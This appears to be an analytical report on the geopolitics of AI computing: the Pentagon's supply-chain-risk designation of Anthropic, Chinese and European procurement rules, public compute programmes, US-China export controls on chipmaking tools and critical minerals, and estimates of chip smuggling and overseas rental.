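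On this reading, Anthropic's safeguards create the supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court as noting that the safeguards had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but gave little weight to its inability to alter a deployed model, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains its restrictions into each one.

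The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. Lin's view fits the way Trump and Hegseth announced the measures. But the Pentagon made its threat over the contract term, and might not have carried it out if Anthropic had agreed.

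Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA covers deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress didn't intend it to reach a contractor that honestly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could give the Pentagon similar leverage over all of them. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

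On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that a rehearing was likely. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

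A win may come too late to restore much of Anthropic's defence business. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, about seven months after the designation. The Pentagon had a fairly good alternative, since OpenAI had announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic.

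Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions for the Pentagon, even with billions of dollars at stake. It said that doing so would contradict its founding purpose, and it could also hope that a court would reduce the damage. A developer with less money or weaker convictions might well have signed.

### China's orders for domestic chips

China uses government purchasing to create an alternative to American chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. If a project was less than 30% complete, its owner had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

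The rule covers a large share of the market. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data centre projects in China had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. The rule gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon customers who can't switch back to Nvidia when its next chip comes out. Those customers also have to adapt their software to Chinese chips, which makes the chips easier for others to use.

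China also favours domestic products in ordinary government purchasing. Since January 2026, buyers have reduced the price of a product made in China by 20% when they compare bids. If a foreign product costs 100, a domestic one wins on price as long as

0.8 × domestic price < 100

so it can cost nearly 25% more. Foreign companies' products can qualify if they make them in China and meet the other requirements.

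The data centres bear much of the cost of using Chinese chips. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that these chips used 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. Several local governments responded by cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. These subsidies add to what the state already spends to create demand for the chips.

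Under the concession formula, every improvement in Chinese chips reduces what the United States can demand for access to American ones. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also serve to reduce that leverage. But government orders can't get a chipmaker production equipment it is unable to buy, so purchasing alone probably won't close the gap with American chips.

### Europe's test for sovereign clouds

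European governments rent much of their computing from American companies. Officials worry that Washington could order those companies to hand over data or cut off a service. In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework and opened a tender based on it. The tender covers up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions over six years.

The framework has eight objectives, including control over data, protection from foreign law and independence in the supply chain. For each objective, a provider gets a level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full European control). A provider that misses the required minimum on any objective is excluded. The remaining providers receive a weighted score, which counts towards the award. Supply chain independence has the largest weight, at 20%.

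A cloud company can therefore lose marks for depending on foreign chips, but nearly every European provider depends on them too. In practice, the test separates providers more by who owns and runs them than by whose hardware they use.

The tender is too small to create a European rival to the American clouds. It averages €30 million a year, while Meta's six-year cloud agreement with Google is worth roughly fifty times as much in total. National governments spend far more than the Commission, but they don't have to apply its framework. In April 2025 the Commission announced that it planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to cover public purchases of cloud services across the EU. The act had not become law by early December 2026.

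### Applying for public computing power

The US Department of Energy runs INCITE, which awards up to 60% of the available time on its most powerful open research supercomputers. Researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories can apply, and they don't have to be American. Outside experts rank proposals by scientific merit, and the computing centres check whether each team's software can make good use of such a large machine. INCITE also reserves some time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years.

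A federal task force recommended in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation began a much smaller pilot in January 2024, which relied partly on donations. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. US researchers and teachers can apply, as can small companies that already have certain federal grants. Reviewers consider whether a project fits the programme's aims, needs the resources it requests and is ready to use them. The pilot had supported more than 400 research teams by mid-2025.

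The EU has selected 19 AI factories, centres that offer supercomputer time and technical help to users including companies. Start-ups and other small companies can use them free for research and development. The smallest awards go to eligible applicants in the order they apply. For the largest, experts compare proposals on quality, expected impact and how they would be carried out.

The awards are easier to compare as a number of chips running without a break. Frontier, one of INCITE's supercomputers, has four AMD chips in each node, and each chip has a TPP of about 6,128. A fairly typical award of 500,000 node-hours is therefore equivalent to

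500,000 × 4 × 6,128 / 15,832 ≈ 774,000 H100-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about 88 H100s running all year.

| Use | Size | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI factory, entry-level award | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours | 7 chips for a month |
| AI factory, mid-sized award | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 23 chips for three months |
| INCITE award on Frontier | 500,000 node-hours | 88 H100s for a year |
| Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.8 million H100-hours | 3,500 H100s for a year |
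| xAI's Memphis data centre (2024) | All its chips | About 100,000 H100s |

Training Meta's model once would take 40 such INCITE awards, and that model is now more than two years old. Measured by TPP, all of Frontier is equivalent to about 14,600 H100s, or 15% of what xAI had in Memphis in 2024. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

### Who gains from public computing

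A university group that owns eight chips could do new kinds of research with access to 88 for a year, such as training small models from scratch, testing safety methods on open-weight models or repeating a company's experiments. Most of this work has no commercial customer, so public programmes widen access to research.

Public computing awards do much less for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI or Google. An award lasts for a limited time and pays for research or development. A start-up might build a good model with free European computing, but it would then have to rent commercial capacity to serve its users, so the award only postpones the problem if that capacity is scarce.

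Public programmes could have more effect if they concentrated their capacity on fewer projects. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open language model trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips of the Alps supercomputer. The training occupied a large part of this national machine, leaving less for other scientists. A programme that spreads its computing time across hundreds of teams avoids this conflict, but gives no team enough to train a leading model.

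Some planned machines are much bigger. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that it will build with Nvidia and Oracle. The EU wants several AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These machines could train far larger models than today's public supercomputers can, if their operators gave one project enough time. But their builders need the same chips and grid connections as everyone else, and private partners will probably want much of the capacity in return for their money.

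## Controls on chipmaking tools and minerals, and retaliation

Making an advanced chip requires machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and metals refined mostly in China. Governments on both sides license exports of these goods, so each can hurt the other's chipmakers without restricting finished chips. In 2025 the United States and China both used such controls, then agreed to suspend the broadest ones for a year. In November 2026 they extended the suspension by two months.

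### Lithography machines, parts and service

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. ASML makes deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines as well as EUV ones. DUV light has a longer wavelength, but a chipmaker can still produce fairly advanced chips on the best DUV machines by printing one layer in several passes. This takes longer and spoils more chips.

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government hasn't allowed it. Since September 2023 the company has also needed Dutch licences for its more advanced DUV machines, and a year later the Netherlands replaced the United States as the licensing authority for two older models. The Dutch government can also revoke a licence before the machine ships. At the start of 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked one, which affected a few Chinese customers.

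The machines need maintenance, spare parts and software updates for as long as they run, and Dutch licensing also covers parts and updates for the restricted models. The United States also limits what American citizens and residents may do to support advanced chipmaking in China. When those limits began in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

Refusing service affects machines that a customer already owns. An H200 keeps working in China whatever Washington decides later, but a lithography machine without parts prints fewer good wafers and eventually stops. How soon it stops depends on how many parts the customer has stored and whether a local firm can copy them.

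Some members of Congress want to use this control much more. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch foreign ministry objects that each country should set its own export rules.

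The United States would be asking a Dutch company, ASML, to bear much of the cost. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from there, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Clayton and colleagues also expect buyers who fear a cut-off to develop their own supply.

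### Annual licences for Korean factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in 2022, it exempted these factories, first for a year and then indefinitely. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the exemptions, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". The factories now depend on annual licences that limit how much equipment suppliers can ship. The department said it intended to let the factories keep running but not expand or upgrade.

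An annual licence gives the United States more leverage than a single approval would. Suppose a company can build a $10 billion factory in China and earn $2 billion a year above its running costs, or build the same factory in Korea and earn $1.8 billion. Before it builds, permission to equip the Chinese site is worth only $0.2 billion a year, because the company could choose Korea. After it builds in China, it can't move the factory. If losing American tools and parts would cut its earnings to $0.5 billion a year, each renewal is worth up to $1.5 billion.

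As with the batches of chips for the Gulf, renewal also makes promises easier to enforce, because a factory owner has to apply to the same officials again the next year. But companies can anticipate this, so they will be more reluctant to build another factory on such terms, and they have a reason to install what they can while a licence lasts. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027, even as future access to Western tools became less predictable. That unpredictability may partly explain the increase.

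SK Hynix also had investment in the United States to offer in return. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two factories in Marcy, New York, and wanted equipment to fill empty space at the Dalian plant. It argued that earnings from a bigger Dalian plant would help pay for the New York factories. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that Solidigm's executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. The two sides were also negotiating a separate licence for the equipment needed to keep Dalian running in 2027.

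Kessler, the head of BIS, said the United States didn't want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade production. As of early November his department hadn't formally refused the licence. But a federal tax credit for investments like the one in New York was due to expire at the end of the year, so a long enough delay would cost Solidigm nearly as much as a refusal.

Solidigm then dropped the New York plan, according to people cited in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) on 4 December. The company said only that it was looking at sites around the world and hadn't decided. One source also blamed a slowdown in the flash-memory market, and Solidigm had a strong incentive to exaggerate how much New York depended on Dalian. Still, the United States' refusal to compromise seems to have contributed to the loss of the investment.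 The New York governor's office blamed the Trump administration for failing to remove obstacles to it.

### Gallium and germanium

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Chinese customs recorded exports of 5.15 tonnes of wrought gallium and 8.63 tonnes of wrought germanium in July, and none of either in August. Exports resumed over the following months as China granted licences. AI processors consist mainly of silicon, but gallium goes into radio chips, power converters and some of the lasers that connect servers, and germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses.

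In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, China tightened its own export controls. The first clause of its new notice barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Under the second clause, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States were "not to be permitted in principle" (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026), which is close to an American presumption of denial. The second clause also required stricter checks on who would use Chinese graphite and for what.

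Germanium prices outside China rose from just over $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 to almost $5,000 in September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, which cited the price-reporting firm Fastmarkets. Akimitsu also reports a sharp rise for gallium. But the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would reduce American output by only $3.4 billion, about 0.01%. Most of that loss would fall on a few industries, and the national total doesn't capture the effect of a missing component on a radar programme.

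Withholding gallium costs China very little at first. Akimitsu puts world production in 2025 at 909 tonnes, which would be worth $909 million even at a generous $1,000 a kilogram. That is about a tenth of the sales ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. The low cost makes China's threat to withhold gallium fairly believable. The main losses come later, when customers find other suppliers or other governments retaliate.

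### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which make very strong magnets. Car motors and the fast-moving parts of chipmaking machines use these magnets. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Its magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week. The United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China issued more licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

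BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to address a weakness in the Entity List, its register of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The restrictions had generally applied only to the listed company, so an exporter could still sell to a legally separate subsidiary. The law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that the rule extended them to foreign companies in which listed parties, alone or together, owned 50% or more. The rule also applied to owners on BIS's list of military end users and on some Treasury sanctions lists. Where several sets of restrictions could apply, the company faced the strictest.

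This added thousands of companies without BIS having to name them. It also required exporters to find out who owned their customers. Many exporters had begun collecting ownership records and refusing business with subsidiaries they suspected the rule covered.

China responded on 9 October with a rule that would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. A $200 million lithography machine would have met this threshold if it contained $200,000 worth of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would have reviewed exports for making the most advanced chips case by case. In principle, ASML could have needed permission from Beijing to ship a machine from the Netherlands to Taiwan. The United States has long claimed similar authority over foreign goods that contain American technology, and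 China seems to have learned from the US approach.

A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia had already spread quickly to carmakers. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management, saying it feared the loss of European technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and several carmakers had to cut production because they couldn't get these inexpensive parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow exports again.

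### The truce and what followed 9 November 2026

President Trump responded to China's October rules by threatening a further 100% tariff and controls on critical software. On 30 October 2025 he met President Xi in South Korea, and they agreed to ease some of their measures. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 and reduced some tariffs. China suspended the October rules for a year, and soon afterwards also suspended its 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

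The United States and China both extended their one-year suspensions until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China extended its suspension on the same day.

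| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | Suspended for two months from 10 November, but exporters need licences |
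| China's April 2025 rare-earth licensing | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

The United States gave up a rule to stop listed Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries. BIS says it will consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking, so it hasn't dropped the idea. For now, exporters have to look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

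China's suspension left several controls in place. Exporters supplying any of the 16 American entities must still apply to the commerce ministry, which will grant licences to those that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ban on supplying the American military also remains, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. The April 2025 licensing system stayed in force too, so Chinese officials can slow rare-earth shipments without breaking the truce or announcing anything. Shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the 2025 dispute.

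### Rebuilding refining outside China

China's power over these metals would be very hard to remove if nobody else had the ore. Akimitsu tests this by comparing where each mineral lies in the ground with where companies mine and refine it. Concentration rises at each stage for every mineral with figures for all three. These are China's shares:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing |
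|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Cobalt | 1.3% | Under 3% | 79% |

Akimitsu concludes that China's position in minerals comes from refineries it built rather than from geology, so other countries can build them too. Cobalt is the clearest case. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the world's supply, but China refines most of it. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's rare-earth reserves and almost as large a share of its graphite reserves, but produces almost none of either.

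Other countries seem able to build refineries, but keeping them open is harder. Reserves are only the deposits that companies can mine profitably at current prices, and a refinery also needs steady ore, committed buyers and people who know the process. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all once produced gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. China also restricts access to the know-how. In December 2023 it banned exports of rare-earth separation technology, much as the Netherlands withholds its best lithography machines.

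Gallium is probably the easiest to replace. It occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and a plant that already turns bauxite into alumina can add equipment to recover it. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production.

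Several companies have plans to do this:

- **Australia:** Alcoa and Japanese partners, with support from three governments, plan to recover up to 100 tonnes a year.
- **Greece:** Metlen plans 50 tonnes a year by 2028, as part of a €295.5 million investment that also covers bauxite and alumina.
- **South Korea:** Korea Zinc plans about 15 tonnes a year from 2028, for 55.7 billion won (roughly $40 million).

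Together the projects would produce 165 tonnes of gallium, equal to 18% of world production in 2025, compared with about 9 tonnes from outside China now. All this would cost a tiny fraction of what TSMC spends on factories in a year. The projects may be delayed, and crude gallium still needs purifying before chipmakers can use it, but the United States and its allies could plausibly cover their most important needs by the end of the decade.

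Rare earths will take longer, because a new mine typically takes more than a decade to go from discovery to first production, including four or five years of construction, and building a refinery adds to that. There is also no good alternative to new supply. Ferrite magnets, the main substitute, have about a tenth of the strength of rare-earth magnets, and recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets.

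The US government has therefore started to guarantee prices. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it for ten years at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet materials. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. This protects the company from the kind of price war that drives new refiners out of the market. MP also plans a large magnet factory that should open in 2028.

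The truce may make these projects harder to finance. When China resumes gallium exports, prices elsewhere should fall, and a recovery plant that looked profitable during the ban may no longer look so. Buyers who can get Chinese gallium again also have less reason to pay for an alternative. A government that wants the alternative has to keep supporting it after the shortage eases.

### Deterrence or delay

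Each side had something to gain from enforcing its own rule and much to lose from the other's. Suppose that in each period a government gains 10 from enforcing its rule and the other government loses 30. If both enforce, each loses 20, and if both suspend, each gets zero. A government that considered only the current period would enforce, because it would be 10 better off whatever the other did. But if the other would retaliate in every later period, the government gains 10 once and loses 20 in each of those periods, so it does better to suspend its rule unless it cares very little about the future.

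The result changes once one side finds another supplier. If new refineries reduced America's loss from 30 to 5, the United States would come out 5 ahead even with both rules in force, and would have no reason to keep suspending its own rule. China could reach the same position by making enough of its own chipmaking tools. The truce therefore depends on both countries staying vulnerable, but both are spending heavily to reduce their dependence on each other.

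The simplest reading of the past year is that the United States and China deterred each other. The United States issued a rule on national security grounds and suspended it about six weeks later, and China suspended the 0.1% threshold before it took effect. Both had carried out smaller versions of their threats in the spring, so neither could dismiss the other's as a bluff.

Others think China got the better deal. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that the United States had "gained nothing" strategically, while China had won an easing of the technology embargo and more room on Taiwan (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that China had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. Like the annual licences for Korean factories, China's slow licensing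 gives the other side a reason to behave well until the next decision.

Chinese state media present the extensions as goodwill. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the gallium decision a sign of flexibility. Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China made a more modest claim: after the American midterm elections and the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, even keeping talks going was "a significant step".

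The events of November 2026 suggest that deterrence prevents only the most extreme measures. China's hold over rare earths did not stop the American rule on remote access to chips from taking effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures, but five days later it extended the suspension of its gallium ban. It may have judged that the new rule did too little damage to justify using its strongest threat, or wanted to save that threat for the next round of talks. Either way, each government can apparently tighten its controls a fair amount without ending the truce.

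The two governments have therefore delayed the dispute more than settled it, and it isn't obvious which side the delay favours. The United States should become less dependent on Chinese gallium fairly soon, but reducing its dependence on Chinese heavy rare earths should take much longer. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where analysts expect another extension. If the governments keep renewing for two months at a time, they will need at least six more renewals before the Greek and Korean gallium projects are due to start production.

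## How access controls are evaded and outgrown

A company that can't buy the chips it wants can smuggle them, rent someone else's, buy from a domestic maker or do the same work with less computing. Nearly all measurements of these routes concern American controls on AI chips for China. Researchers usually state the amounts in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.3.

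### A smuggling case with guilty pleas

In October 2025 the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's December announcement of the unsealed case, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China.

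The Wire China traced one order through the court documents. A company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit. The full order was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million, or about $23,200 each. Exporting the chips to China required a licence, but selling them to a company in Texas didn't, so the control applied only when someone tried to take them out of the country.

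Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", before the chips left US warehouses described as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to say they were going to China.

At the price in the Lenovo order, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

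### The Megaspeed investigation

In three years, the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to CNN reporting cited in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

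That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but they aren't necessarily in China. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia hadn't catalogued. When Epoch AI estimated total smuggling, it allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had diverted none.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the firm and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which is not a finding that any did (The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026). Since February 2025, Singapore has separately been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and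 Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

Megaspeed says American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspectors found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year" (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)). Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports a more recent allegation that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. That is more than Bloomberg's count of all the chips Megaspeed had imported by November 2025, and the mix is inconsistent with Epoch AI's assumption that about 80% of the missing chips were B200s.

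### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from one indictment, which accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China.

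Some smuggling allegations will be wrong, and investigators will have missed other cases. Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI used a range of 10–80%, with a median of about 25% that draws partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

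It also made an estimate from the Chinese side, where selling these chips is legal, by multiplying the number of dealers by the amount each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Combining them gave a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That combined median would be roughly a third of China's total computing power and about 3% of the world's.

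Other estimates are fairly close. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS (2025) also considered the underlying market data patchy and probably unreliable. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s.

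Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how countries record goods that pass through a third port.

Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a control that smugglers evade still works somewhat like a tax. Smuggling also limits what the US government can demand in return for a licence. If a company can get a smuggled chip for $35,000, it won't pay $25,000 for a licensed one whose conditions would cost it more than $10,000, unless it values a warranty or fears getting caught.

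### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require sellers to give exported AI chips a way to verify their location. One option is for a trusted server to send each chip a coded request and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres away. The round trip to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds.

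A slow response doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, because network congestion also causes delays. A chip that is switched off sends no response, so someone has to follow up on missing responses. The method also fails if a smuggler can copy the chip's secret key and have another device respond from Malaysia.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

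The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed signals, but it could also accept periodic audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The requirement would apply to chips that a company exports or transfers after it takes effect, so it would apparently do little about chips already abroad.

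Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reported that the House's text included all three by 8 December and that Bloomberg expected a vote within days. China had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

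### Renting chips abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model on B200s, which it isn't allowed to buy. It signs a contract with a cloud company in another country, uploads its code and data, and downloads the finished model. The chips stay where they are, so a location check would find nothing wrong.

Tencent made such a deal in December 2025, paying a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips total 540 million TPP, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models in South-East Asian data centres, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. All this was generally legal under US law until the November 2026 rule on remote access. Tencent's deal is 45 times the rule's licensing threshold.

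The total amount of computing that Chinese companies rent is much harder to estimate, because cloud providers don't publish the figure. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) added up figures from press reports and company statements and got about 670,000 H100-equivalents. King also calculated an upper limit of about 9 million by taking the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting those that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to leading American developers. That limit is the size of the whole rental market rather than an estimate of China's share, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower number. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million.

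King says even modest rental could be adding over 60% to China's computing power. If the rented amount was 670,000 H100-equivalents, this implies that China had at most about 1.1 million of its own. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China's own total is nearer 2 million, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million, based on an estimate of what Chinese companies need. The estimates may differ in date and what they count, but rental could equal anything from a quarter to well over half of what China has at home.

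A cloud provider can cut off a rental, but the US government can use this as leverage only if it knows who the customers are. ChinaTalk argues that the government can't enforce even its existing policies without know-your-customer checks or something similar. A Chinese company that loses its rented B200s also has one more reason to try Huawei's chips.

### Chinese chip production in 2026

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, should produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. In H100-equivalents the gap is much wider, at 880,000 to 23 million, according to a study that Epoch AI updated in September. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip is about 6.6 times as fast, so

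3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

and Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

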